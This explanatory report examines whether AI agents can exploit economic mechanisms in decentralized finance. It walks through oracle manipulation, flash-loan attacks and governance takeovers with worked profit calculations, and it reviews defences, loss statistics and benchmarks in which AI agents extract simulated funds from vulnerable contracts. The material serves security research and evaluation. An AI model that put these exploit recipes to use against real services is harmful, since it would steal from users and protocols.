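# Can AI agents discover exploits in economic mechanisms, beyond software bugs?

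## What is a mechanism-level exploit?

A mechanism-level exploit is an attack that profits from how a system's rules, prices or votes respond to behaviour, even when the code runs as written. This is a working definition, and researchers dispute its boundaries. Many of the best-documented cases come from decentralized finance (DeFi), which provides lending, trading and similar services through programs on public blockchains, without a bank or broker. *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes two crypto thefts in April 2026 that netted almost $600 million in total. TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, thinks the attackers probably used AI to pick their targets and design the attacks.

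DeFi also loses money to ordinary software bugs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, found a typical one in a service that lets anyone launch a new digital token. The service collects fees on trades in the token and is supposed to share them with a person whom the token's creator names. If the creator named nobody, the program would pay that share to any caller who supplied an address, because the programmer had left out a check. Adding the check fixes the bug, and understanding the fix requires no knowledge of markets.

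A lender's program might accept a token as security, look up its price, and lend up to half of what the security is worth. If a borrower pledges ten tokens worth $1,000 each, the program lends at most $5,000. But if somebody has just pushed the quoted price to $4,000, the program lends up to $20,000 against the same ten tokens, and the borrower can keep the loan and abandon security worth $10,000. Every line of the program works as its author intended, so an auditor who compares the code with its specification could easily pass it. To see the danger, the auditor has to ask where the price comes from, what it would cost to move it, and who would gain from doing so.

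### The building blocks

A blockchain is a database of transactions that many computers share and keep in sync, adding new entries in batches called blocks. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for DeFi, and a family of others can run the same kind of program, called a smart contract. A smart contract is stored on the blockchain and holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Anyone can call it, as can other smart contracts, and its owners often cannot change it afterwards. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on smart-contract security, includes 541 past attacks, only 153 of which hit contracts designed to allow their code to be replaced.

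Because contracts can call each other, developers can build new services by combining existing ones. In *SoK*, a survey of how DeFi works and fails, Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) call this composability and count it among DeFi's defining properties. Composability is convenient, but it can make a lending service depend on a market that its own developers neither run nor watch.

Transactions on Ethereum and similar blockchains are atomic, which means their steps either all take effect or all fail. If one step fails, the earlier ones are undone, and the sender loses only the network's processing fee. Werner and colleagues point out that an attack that fits inside one atomic transaction therefore carries almost no financial risk, since it either makes a profit or is undone. It also gives nobody else a chance to react partway through.

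An automated market maker is a smart contract that trades two assets from a pool and sets the price by a formula based on the pool's balances. It needs neither of the two traditional arrangements, an order book that matches buyers with sellers or a dealer who trades with familiar clients. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, explains in *Trading in the DeFi era* that keeping an order book on a blockchain would be very expensive, and that the dealer arrangement does not suit a market where everyone is anonymous.

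One common formula keeps the product of the two balances constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $100,000. The price is the ratio of the two, $1,000 a token. If a trader pays in another $100,000, then, ignoring fees, the pool must give out 50 tokens to keep the product the same. It now holds 50 tokens and $200,000, so the price is $4,000. In a pool ten times as large, the same payment would raise the price only to $1,210. A given sum therefore moves the price more in a smaller pool, and many pools are small.

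The price in such a pool is meant to move. When it differs from the price elsewhere, arbitrageurs buy the token where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive until the gap closes. Werner and colleagues note that this difference is not in itself an exploit. The problem arises when another contract uses the pool's price to value the token.

That other contract is using the pool as an oracle, the source from which a smart contract takes a price or other fact. A smart contract can read only what is on the blockchain, so any other information must be reported to it. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (BIS, 2023) describes oracles as the way DeFi imports real-world data. Some oracles pass on prices from outside exchanges, while others just report the current ratio in a pool.

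The lender's problem can now take a more exact form. Let *q* be the number of tokens pledged, *c* the share of their value that the lender is willing to lend, *p* the true price and *r* the price that the oracle reports. The lender intends this rule:

debt ≤ *c* × *q* × *p*

The program enforces this one:

debt ≤ *c* × *q* × *r*

While *r* stays close to *p*, the two rules agree and the lender is safe. Werner and colleagues define a family of exploits in which the rules disagree, meaning that a property the designers intended holds on the reported facts but fails on the true ones, or the reverse. An attacker can cause this disagreement deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. In November 2020, the price of Dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar, briefly reached $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase. An oracle passed a price of $1.23 to the lending service Compound, which then treated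 sound loans as unsafe and allowed the forced sale of about $89 million of borrowers' security.

Moving a price takes money, which flash loans can supply. A flash loan is an unsecured loan that the borrower must repay within the atomic transaction that issues it. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction fails, including the loan itself. The lender therefore runs no risk of default, whatever the size of the loan, and has no reason to ask who the borrower is. Ordinary DeFi loans, by contrast, require collateral worth more than the loan.

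Flash loans were invented for arbitrage, not theft, and arbitrage is still their main use. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), a Bank of Canada staff paper, counted nearly 24 million flash loans on 11 blockchains between 2020 and January 2025, worth more than US$3 trillion in total and over US$2 trillion in 2024 alone. More than three quarters of the loans funded arbitrage. In these trades, the borrower buys in one pool, sells in another, repays the loan and keeps the difference, which brings the two prices closer together. Most of these arbitrage loans are tiny, with a median of around US$100 or less. Other borrowers use flash loans to pay off someone else's failing debt in exchange for discounted collateral, which protects the lending service, or to swap the collateral behind their own loan for a different token without first finding the cash to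 close the loan.

Flash loans reduce the capital an attacker needs to start with. Werner and colleagues note that a rich trader could distort a pool without a flash loan. With one, anybody who can write the program has roughly the same means for the length of one transaction.

Smart contracts also respond to votes. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members, usually token holders, vote on changes and spending. The tokens that carry votes are called governance tokens, and anyone can generally buy them. According to Werner and colleagues, a member needs a minimum holding to make a proposal, which is written as executable code and needs a minimum number of votes to pass. A passed proposal therefore changes the contracts directly, and often no official can block it. In a governance takeover, an attacker gains enough voting power in a DAO to pass a proposal that enriches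 the attacker, which can work even if the vote-counting program has no bugs.

### Why researchers test AI on blockchains

Researchers who want to measure whether AI can mount attacks of this kind often use DeFi, mostly for practical reasons. Xiao and colleagues explain that the code and transaction logic of these services are publicly available on the blockchain, so an agent in a test can study what a real attacker would study. But in 116 of the 541 attacks that Huang and colleagues assembled, the developers had published no readable source, so an agent has to work from the compiled machine code.

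The damage is also easy to measure in a smart contract, because the loss appears in the balances. For a flaw in ordinary software, an analyst has to guess how many people use the software, what an intruder would do next and what repairs would cost. Xiao and colleagues check whether the agent finished with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with, a threshold meant to exclude trivial arbitrage.

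Researchers can also replay past attacks. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) stress in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that these systems are deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and the same transactions always give the same result. Researchers can therefore test an agent on a forked chain, a private copy of a blockchain frozen at a past moment, without touching real funds. Peng and colleagues freeze theirs one block before the real attack, so every loan, pool and token balance is as the attacker found it.

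This convenience comes with two weaknesses. First, famous attacks have public write-ups that a model may have read in training, in which case a good score shows recall more than reasoning. The usual remedy is to test on post-cutoff cases, which are incidents that happened after the model's training data ends. The second weakness gets less attention and matters more for economic attacks than for bugs. A forked chain is a frozen copy, so nobody else is trading on it. This makes little difference for an attack that fits in one atomic transaction, because other traders could not have intervened anyway. But an attack that has to hold a price up for an hour, or win a vote over several days, depends on what other people do in the meantime.

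### Spotting, planning and carrying out

An AI agent, in these tests, is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It reads code, runs a command and uses the result to choose its next step, until it stops or runs out of time. Xiao and colleagues give their agent a command line, a file editor, a forked chain and 60 minutes. It also starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency, so it doesn't have to raise money.

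To profit from a weakness, an agent needs three abilities that are worth keeping apart. It has to spot the weakness, which in the lender's case means noticing that somebody could move the price. It has to plan an attack that makes money: how far the price will go, what that costs, what there is to borrow against it, and whether anything remains after fees. And it has to carry the plan out, by writing transactions that actually run and leave a profit. For the fee-sharing bug, the plan is almost contained in the discovery, since whoever notices that the program pays any caller knows what to do next. Park and Gleason, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, draw the same contrast between missing access checks, where the path from flaw to theft is short, and price manipulation, where the attacker has to assemble several steps that pay off only in combination. (They published through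 a16z crypto, a venture investor in the sector.)

In tests by Peng and colleagues, agents were better at spotting flaws than at profiting from them. The tests used 22 real incidents that occurred after the models' training cutoffs. The best agent spotted the flaw in 65% of them. When five agents then had to turn flaws into profit on a forked chain, with no hints, they failed in all 110 attempts. The tests took place in February and March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used, so the success rate is probably no longer zero. The result also doesn't show why the agents failed, because an attempt can fail through a bad plan or through errors in the code that carries out a good one.

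Park and Gleason found that much of the agent's difficulty was in planning. In the failures they examined, the agent had identified the weakness correctly, but sometimes it missed a step that the profit depended on, and sometimes it had the right strategy but dropped it because it misjudged the return.

A test can also remove the need for one of the abilities, which makes scores hard to compare. Huang and colleagues measure detection and exploitation as separate tasks, and in the exploitation task they tell the agent which function is at fault and what type of flaw it has. An agent that does well on that task has shown that it can plan and carry out an attack on a flaw someone else has found. Xiao and colleagues give no such help and score the end result in dollars, which captures differences that a count of successes would miss. On one contract, OpenAI's GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated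 funds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw because it also looked for everything else the flaw exposed.

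## How do oracle manipulation and flash-loan attacks work, and how common are they?

Oracle manipulation means distorting the price that a smart contract reads, so that the contract lends, pays or trades based on a false price. The simplest kind targets a contract that takes its price directly from an automated market maker's trading pool, where a formula determines exactly how far each trade moves the price.

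### How one trade moves a price

The formula that keeps the product of a pool's two balances constant is called the constant-product rule:

*x* × *y* = *k*

Here *x* is the number of tokens in the pool and *y* is the number of dollars. Ignoring fees, *k* stays the same through every trade. The price of a token is *y* ÷ *x*.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and $2,000,000. Its price is $2,000 per ETH, and the product *k* is 2 billion. A trader buys ETH for $1,000,000. The pool now holds $3,000,000, so its ETH has to fall to about 667 to keep *k* at 2 billion. The trader receives about 333 ETH at an average price of $3,000, and the pool's price rises to $4,500.

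The quote has more than doubled, although the dollars in the pool grew by only 50%. A purchase adds dollars and removes ETH at the same time, so the price is multiplied by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. A larger pool would be harder to distort, but a developer can't count on finding one. Anyone can open a pool, and Mandin identified more than 430,000 of them on the 11 blockchains in his study.

If a lender lends up to half the value of the collateral, as in the earlier example, ten ETH worth $20,000 should support a loan of at most $10,000. At the distorted price, the limit rises to $22,500, so a borrower who takes the full amount and never repays it leaves the lender $2,500 short.

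The pool would charge about $4,500 for the next small fraction of an ETH, so its quote is accurate in that sense. The lender's mistake is to treat the price of one small trade in one pool as the value of ETH in general.

Others besides lenders are exposed. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, keeps a catalogue of smart-contract weaknesses, and its entry *SCWE-113* also mentions the minting of new tokens and forced sales of collateral. Forced sales hurt other borrowers, as in the Compound case.

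### Averaging the price over time

One defence is to use an average price instead of the latest one. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, March 2020) describes a version of the Uniswap automated market maker that lets other contracts calculate a time-weighted average price (TWAP), in which each price counts in proportion to how long it lasted.

Suppose the quote in the example stays at $4,500 for 12 seconds, which is the gap between two Ethereum blocks, and is $2,000 for the rest of a 30-minute window. The window has 1,800 seconds, so the average is:

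(12 × 4,500 + 1,788 × 2,000) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2,017

A lender who uses this average values the ten ETH at about $20,170 and lends at most $10,085, so a distortion that more than doubled the quote raises the loan limit by less than 1%.

Time-weighted averaging is even more effective against flash loans. The borrower has to repay within a single atomic transaction, and a price distortion that begins and ends within one transaction has no duration, so it gets no weight in the average. To move the average, an attacker has to keep the price distorted for a while, which a flash loan cannot fund.

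Keeping the price wrong is expensive because arbitrageurs will sell ETH into a pool that pays too much for it, so the attacker has to keep buying to hold the price up. According to Uniswap's guide for developers, the cost of manipulating a simple average rises roughly in proportion to both the pool's liquidity and the length of the window. *Price manipulation attacks in DeFi*, a guide from the blockchain security firm Nethermind, adds that anyone who holds such a lopsided position for half an hour also risks the market moving against them.

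A shorter window makes the average much easier to distort. Over one minute instead of thirty, the same 12-second distortion would lift the average to $2,500. OWASP advises using long windows with several observations, keeping a minimum time between them, and comparing the result with an outside source. Chaos Labs, a firm that analyses financial risk in DeFi, says 30 minutes is typical. It also notes that the third version of Uniswap uses a geometric mean, which multiplies prices together instead of adding them. This dampens short spikes a little more, and would give about $2,011 over the 30-minute window.

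Time-weighted average prices (TWAPs) are still less safe than the arithmetic suggests. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022) argued in *TWAP Oracle Attacks* that manipulating them can be orders of magnitude cheaper than previously known attacks suggested.

Average prices can also cause losses when nobody manipulates the market. Nethermind points out that they lag behind the true price in a sharp move, and that the stale price can itself be exploited. Suppose the true price of ETH suddenly drops from $2,000 to $800. Five minutes later, the 30-minute average is still $1,800, and a lender who relies on it will lend $900 against an ETH worth $800, which is the kind of loss the average was meant to prevent. A longer window makes manipulation harder but worsens this lag, so a developer has to guess which danger is greater for a given token.

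### Prices from outside, and limits on sudden moves

A lender can avoid the pool's quote by taking a price from outside the blockchain. An outside feed can react quickly to a real crash, and a trade in one small pool should hardly affect it, but the lender has to trust whoever supplies the price. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022), in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, call the average from a pool a "trustless price feed" because it needs no such supplier. Werner and colleagues warn that a central supplier may at some point earn more by reporting a false price than a true one. Using a group of independent suppliers reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the blockchain cannot check what they report, so the system has to rely on a reward for honesty, which may not be large enough.

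Honest suppliers can also make mistakes. On June 25, 2019, a price feed used by Synthetix, which offers tokens that track the prices of other assets, reported the Korean won at 1,000 times its true value. According to *So you want to use a price oracle*, by the security researcher samczsun, further errors in the oracle system caused it to accept the wrong price, and a trading bot made more than $1 billion by trading on it. The Synthetix team persuaded the bot's owner to return the money in exchange for a reward.

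The obvious response is to combine several price sources. If a contract takes the middle value of five prices, two of them can be badly wrong without doing much harm, but the method offers little protection if three of them copy the same source. Synthetix also ran into this problem in 2019. *Oracles and pricing*, a guide from another security firm, Sigma Prime, describes how Synthetix used several feeds, some of them from outside the blockchain, to price a token tied to the lending service Maker. Most of those feeds depended heavily on the same Uniswap pool, so an attacker who traded in that pool could shift the combined price and profit from a position on Synthetix.

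A cruder defense is to limit sudden price moves. A contract can refuse any price that differs too much from the last one, or allow only a small change per block. OWASP's *SCWE-028*, the entry on price manipulation, also recommends circuit breakers, which halt operations when something looks wrong. A limit on price moves would have caught the thousandfold error in the price of the won. But in a real crash, the contract would either keep using an outdated price or stop borrowers from adding collateral when they need to. Someone also has to set the limit and decide when to restart the service, so users must trust a few people in emergencies, which the design was meant to avoid.

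In simulations reported in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), a combination of such defences kept the price after an attack within 5% of its correct value. For the pool in the example, the quote would be at most $2,100, an error that a lender with a 50% cushion could easily absorb. But a simulation can include only the attacks its designers thought of, and a real attacker can study the defences first.

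ETH trades in many places, so a lender can choose among independent prices, but a new token may trade only in a single small pool. Every price source the lender combines then depends on that pool, and better design can't change this. The defences are therefore weakest for the tokens whose prices are cheapest to move. A cautious lender can refuse such tokens or lend very little against them, but lending services compete partly by accepting new tokens.

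### What a flash loan adds

The trader in the example needed $1,000,000. Before 2020, that requirement alone would have ruled out most people who noticed that a lender was using a pool's quoted price, but a flash loan removes the need to already have the money.

Developers of a service called Marble came up with flash loans in 2018, and the lending service Aave put the idea into practice in January 2020. Mandin traces the first flash loan to January 17 of that year. It was for $33.10 and apparently funded an arbitrage trade. The first attacks followed within weeks. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* analyses two from February 2020, which took about $350,000 and $600,000. At least one of them was an oracle manipulation.

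Flash loans cost very little. Mandin puts the average fee at about 0.003% of the loan, or $30 on a million dollars, and 18 of the 93 lenders in his data never charged a fee. Most lenders can lend only what their pools hold. A few offer flash mints, which create new tokens for the transaction and destroy them on repayment, so there is almost no limit on the size of the loan. Mandin counted only about 4,000 flash mints among nearly 24 million loans.

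Arbitrage accounts for most flash loans, but the loans used in attacks are far larger, averaging millions of dollars. Lenders have earned a little over $90 million in flash-loan fees since 2020, roughly a third of it from loans used in known attacks. The true share may be higher, because Mandin could not classify 13% of the loans. These are closer in size to the attack loans than to the others, so he suspects that many of them funded unreported attacks.

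In the attacks that Mandin reviews, flash loans supply the large sums that expose a weakness, but the weakness itself is in the targeted contract. The 2022 attack on the trading service Mango Markets needed no flash loan. Without flash loans, every lender that relies on a pool's latest quote would still be vulnerable, although fewer people could exploit it.

Flash loans give attackers the capital they need, so the main limit on who can carry out these attacks is skill. Mandin concludes from the technical demands that flash-loan users are generally highly sophisticated. An AI agent with the same skill would face no shortage of capital.

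### How common the attacks are

The figures on frequency and on losses point in different directions, so it helps to take them separately.

The most detailed study of losses is by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger, in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took $1.211 billion. Over the same period they counted 254 successful DeFi attacks of all kinds, with losses of $6.568 billion. Flash loans were therefore involved in 28% of the attacks and 18% of the losses.

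Those losses are large, but smaller than the reputation of flash loans suggests. Bank Underground's *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, put thefts from DeFi at $6.5 billion or more and described flash loans as "often at the centre" of them. By Hall and Stieger's count, more than four fifths of the losses did not involve flash loans. They call the attacks significant "but not existential". Losses from the attacks exceeded 0.5% of the amount borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period.

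Hall and Stieger also split the attacks into those that manipulate a price feed and those that abuse a flaw in a service's own logic. Logic flaws made up 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. Chowdhary reads this as attackers moving away from oracle manipulation, and that may be right, but the shares depend on a few very large thefts. Attacks of $10 million or more account for over 88% of all the losses. The largest took $197 million, and the 2022 governance attack on Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to hold at one dollar, took $181 million. Together these two make up 31% of the total, so one theft more or less in either group could change the shares considerably. "Logic" is also a broad label, since it covers attacks like Beanstalk's that buy votes, and these exploit incentives at least as much as attacks that move a price.

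For the number of attacks, the best source is a census by Kou and Shen (2026), in *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost*. They examined 901 attacks from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection in which volunteers reproduce real incidents as working programs. The collection runs from July 2017 to October 2026. Of the 901 attacks, 149 carry a label for price or oracle manipulation, and about 85% of those 149 used flash funding. The yearly figures show no sign of a decline:

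| Year | Reproduced attacks | Price or oracle manipulation | No label | Manipulation as a share of labelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 133 | 23 | 54 | 29% |
| 2023 | 220 | 42 | 56 | 26% |
| 2024 | 191 | 23 | 38 | 15% |
| 2025 | 159 | 29 | 25 | 22% |
| 2026 (to October) | 146 | 30 | 15 | 23% |

Kou and Shen sorted the collection's own labels by keyword. Almost a quarter of the attacks had no label that they could match, and this affects the early years most, so the 29% for 2022 is less reliable than the 23% for 2026. A few labels are also doubtful, because in three of the 149 cases the attacker did not change any price. The collection contains only attacks that succeeded and that someone reproduced.

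Even so, the collection's count is much higher than Hall and Stieger's. It has 67 cases of price or oracle manipulation from 2021 to 2023 alone, nearly as many as the 72 flash-loan attacks of every type that they found in four and a half years. This is probably partly because the collection includes thefts of a few thousand dollars, while the smallest attack in their study took $80,000.

Size also helps to explain why flash-loan attacks now account for such a small share of losses. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* finds that they caused 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and less than 1% in 2025. Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, credits better oracles, including time-weighted averages, and designers who now assume that someone will try to manipulate prices within a single transaction. The median theft of any kind also fell, from $6 million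 in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*, which also draws on Immunefi's research, reports a record number of attacks in the first half of 2026 and losses of about $972 million, with flash-loan attacks making up a fraction of a percent.

So the attacks may be about as frequent as before but take much less money, because the large services have fixed their oracles and attackers can now target only small services. This explanation fits both sets of numbers and the limits of the defences, since the tokens that are hardest to protect tend to belong to small services.

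However, some of the fall probably comes from how people sort the cases. A single attack can involve a flash loan, a distorted price and a logic flaw, and whoever compiles the statistics has to choose one. Immunefi attributes 89% of the losses in 2025 to flaws in the logic of individual services. Chowdhary mentions Bunni, an exchange that shut down in October 2025 after losing $8.4 million in a flash-loan exploit. That loss alone is more than 1% of Immunefi's $680 million total for the year, so Immunefi must have filed Bunni under another heading.

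Figures for flash-loan losses leave out attacks that exploit price oracles by other means, and these can also be large. Early in 2026, Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million. Immunefi describes a six-month operation by North Korean attackers, who deceived people inside the project and combined governance manipulation with abuse of an oracle. OWASP's list of the main smart-contract risks for 2026, which draws on incidents and surveys from 2025, ranks price oracle manipulation third and flash-loan attacks fourth.

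For tests of AI agents, the number of attacks is more useful than the amount stolen. The thirty cases in the first ten months of 2026, about three a month, give researchers a steady supply of attacks that happened after a model's training cutoff. If most of them used flash loans, as most attacks in the full census did, they are also well suited to tests on a forked chain.

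## How do governance takeovers work, and has AI been tested on them?

A governance takeover targets votes instead of prices. It is hard to reproduce on a forked chain because it usually takes days, and other members can respond during that time.

### How a DAO decides

*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that most DAOs share. A member who holds enough tokens submits a proposal, which contains a text for people to read and code for the blockchain to run. After a set delay, the contract records how many tokens each account holds. This snapshot fixes everyone's voting power for that proposal, so tokens bought later don't count. Voting then stays open for a fixed period. The proposal passes if most votes are in favour and turnout reaches a minimum called the quorum. In many DAOs it then waits in a timelock, a second delay, before anyone can run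 its code. In March 2024, Uniswap's DAO waited just under two days before voting began and then kept the vote open for about five and a half days.

Many DAOs also require holders to delegate their votes, either to themselves or to someone else, before the snapshot. Tokens that haven't been delegated can't vote. Delegation lets busy members rely on people who follow the proposals, but the delegated tokens may be only a small part of the total supply.

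Some DAOs vote outside the blockchain, which is free for the voters. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that half of them do this. The result of such a vote can't take effect by itself. A trusted group usually has to carry it out, and that group can refuse.

### When control costs less than the treasury

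Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million voting tokens, which trade at $5 each, and its treasury holds $10 million in other assets. Buying a majority of all the tokens would cost at least $25 million, far more than the treasury holds. But if members have delegated only 1.5 million tokens, an attacker with slightly more than that can outvote them, provided nobody reacts in time. Those votes would cost about $7.5 million at the quoted price, so the attacker would make about $2.5 million by stealing the treasury, even if the tokens became worthless afterward.

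More generally, let *T* be the value of the treasury without the DAO's own tokens, *V* the price of the votes needed, and *d* the fraction of their value that those tokens lose once the attack is known. Ignoring fees and interest, the attacker's profit is:

*T* − *d* × *V*

The treasury figure leaves out the DAO's own tokens because their price would probably collapse along with the DAO. An attacker who buys votes is sure to profit if *T* exceeds *V*, and may profit from a smaller treasury if the tokens keep some of their value.

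An attacker does better by borrowing the tokens than by buying them, because a borrower returns them afterwards and so avoids the fall in price, although an ordinary loan still requires collateral. Bribing delegates could be cheaper still, because they often control far more votes than their own tokens carry and would lose little if the price crashed. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, so anyone who took a bribe would risk their reputation and possibly criminal charges.

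Feichtinger and colleagues compared the value of the treasury with the value of delegated votes in 26 DAOs, using data from the end of March 2024. It was fairly common for the treasury to be worth more, but often only because it held so many of the DAO's own tokens. Uniswap's treasury, which held only Uniswap's own tokens, was worth 187% of its delegated votes. Ampleforth was the exception, with a treasury worth about five times its delegated votes even excluding its own tokens.

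Gitcoin's treasury was worth 41% of its delegated votes on the same measure, close to a different danger threshold of 50%. Above that level, the holders of a bare majority of the delegated votes could divide the treasury among themselves and gain more than their own tokens are worth. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case in which this had happened.

Turnout was low. In the DAOs that require delegation, about a third of the delegated tokens were used to vote on average, and across the whole sample only about 5% of all tokens were. In six DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all the delegated votes combined, so its owner could have gained a majority just by delegating those tokens.

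The price of the votes is hard to estimate because a large purchase on an automated market maker pushes up the price. The two Uniswap versions studied didn't have enough tokens for sale to match all the delegated votes in any of the 26 DAOs, though for two DAOs they had enough to match the average number of votes cast. Exchanges run by companies offer more tokens, but outsiders can't easily measure how many.

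An attack on the lending service Compound in July 2024 used that supply. Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 tokens to the attackers, who had gathered most of them through four such exchanges and borrowed the rest from Compound itself. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum suspected the attackers had about 325,000. The attackers' first two proposals failed. Fewer people voted against the third, probably because they expected it to fail as well, and 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The attack needed no bug in the voting contract, but the attackers had to judge how many opponents would vote a third time and hide their own strength until it was too late to respond.

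### Beanstalk

In April 2022, an attacker cast the decisive vote and stole Beanstalk's assets in a single transaction. The attacker had already submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but transferred Beanstalk's assets instead. Beanstalk had an emergency rule, meant for urgent repairs, that allowed a proposal with two-thirds support to take effect immediately. The attacker used flash loans worth about $1 billion to gain a temporary majority of the votes, passed the proposal under this rule, and repaid the loans after the assets were transferred.

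Feichtinger and colleagues estimate that the attack caused about $182 million in damage, close to Hall and Stieger's $181 million, and that the attacker made a profit of about $76 million. According to *SoK: Stablecoin Designs, Risks, and the Stablecoin LEGO* (2025), the attack also left Beanstalk's token unable to work as a stablecoin.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) points out that Beanstalk's emergency rule could be used only after a 24-hour wait, but this didn't prevent the attack because the attacker simply waited. Beanstalk didn't require any time between acquiring tokens and voting with them. If it had counted balances from even one block earlier, the borrowed money would have bought no votes, because a flash loan begins and ends within one transaction.

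A delay between the vote and the execution would have helped less directly. The borrowed votes might still have counted, as they did in October 2020, when the project BProtocol used a flash loan to help pass its own proposal at the lending service MakerDAO. But Beanstalk's users would have had time to withdraw their money or organize a response. After the attack, Beanstalk gave a group of people control over execution through a wallet that requires several signatures.

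### Snapshots, delays and vetoes

Pahari and colleagues reviewed 28 DAO incidents that Feichtinger's team had collected and found 16 that different governance rules would have prevented. They call these governance attacks. Six came from bugs in the governance contract, and in the other ten the attacker acquired tokens. The remaining 12 incidents involved flaws in the service that the DAO ran, members who failed to check what they were voting on, or bribery, which Pahari's team thinks no set of rules can eliminate.

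Five of the ten token attacks failed, and in each of them a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Pahari and colleagues see a "dire need" for such oversight. The pattern suggests that oversight helps, but ten cases are few, and attacks also fail for other reasons. For example, in early 2022 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed many of MakerDAO's tokens to swing a vote, then returned them without voting after other people noticed.

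A veto is also useless if its holder isn't paying attention. In September 2021, an attacker bought 4% of Yuan Finance's voting tokens and passed a proposal that handed over control of its governance. Yuan's original developers could have cancelled the proposal but didn't, and the attacker took about $280,000. The developers used their veto to block later attempts on the treasury.

A veto also gives the last word to a small group, which is what a DAO was supposed to avoid. The lending service Venus faced this problem in 2021, when someone proposed taking control of its finances and promised $29 million in tokens to supporters. The proposal won a majority, and the developers cancelled it on their own authority. Most people would probably call that the right decision, but it showed that the developers could overrule the voters whenever they chose. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied,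 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Compound had nobody either when it was attacked, and its members appointed someone afterwards.

Delays give members time to notice an attack, but they also slow urgent repairs, which is why Beanstalk had its emergency rule. Eight of the 48 DAOs had effectively no delay before voting, and nine of the 24 that vote on the blockchain had none before execution. A few DAOs guard against last-minute voting instead. Lido, which manages pooled deposits of Ethereum's currency, accepts only "no" votes on the final day, and three others extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound attack.

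Snapshots stop flash loans, but they don't stop a buyer who can afford to hold the tokens for a while. A badly timed snapshot can also favor the proposer. In 2023, an audit of the voting system Snapshot X found that it counted balances from the block just before a proposal appeared. Only the proposer knew when that would be and could arrange to hold extra tokens then. The developers moved the count to just before voting starts, which can be long enough after the proposal appears for everyone to prepare.

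*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes a time-weighted snapshot, which bases voting power on average holdings over time, much as a time-weighted average price averages prices. In a simple version with a 30-day window, someone who bought 3 million tokens yesterday would have the same voting power as a member who had held 100,000 all month. To get full voting power from the purchase, an attacker would have to hold the tokens for weeks and risk a fall in their price. Honest newcomers would also have to wait that long for full voting power.

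Smart-contract developers usually rely on audits to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but audits cover little of the weaknesses behind governance takeovers. Feichtinger and colleagues found that most real incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses, while almost all the problems auditors had reported were in code. Their set of audit findings was small, but audits that found nothing critical also focused on code.

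### What tests of AI cover

Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. Huang and colleagues write that governance manipulation and other attacks that need several transactions "are not represented" in CyberChainBench. They took its cases from DeFiHackLabs, whose volunteers reproduce each incident as a single test call. Even the Beanstalk attack doesn't fully fit that format. The theft took one transaction, but the attacker had to submit a proposal at least a day earlier and count on nobody stopping it.

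As of December 2026, there still appears to be no published benchmark that tests whether an agent can plan or carry out a governance takeover. *Beyond Detection* (July 2026) tests AI systems that write attacks on smart contracts. It uses a standard collection of contracts in which the location of each flaw is marked, along with 11 recent entries from public vulnerability databases. A takeover like the one at Compound has no faulty line of code to mark. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated work on AI in governance.

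In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that chose how to vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. The agent could use the proposal, the forum discussion, the voting record and market movements within three days of the vote. They instructed it to choose whatever would most help the organization grow in the long term. Its choices closely matched the actual votes, whether counted by voter or by token.

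However, the agent could see which side was ahead in the voting, and its market data could include the reaction to the result. An agent could therefore do well by working out what most people wanted and agreeing with them. Someone planning a takeover also has to predict how people will vote, but needs to find occasions when a minority could win, and to work out what the votes would cost and how members would respond to a suspicious purchase. The test replayed old votes, so members could not respond to anything the agent did.

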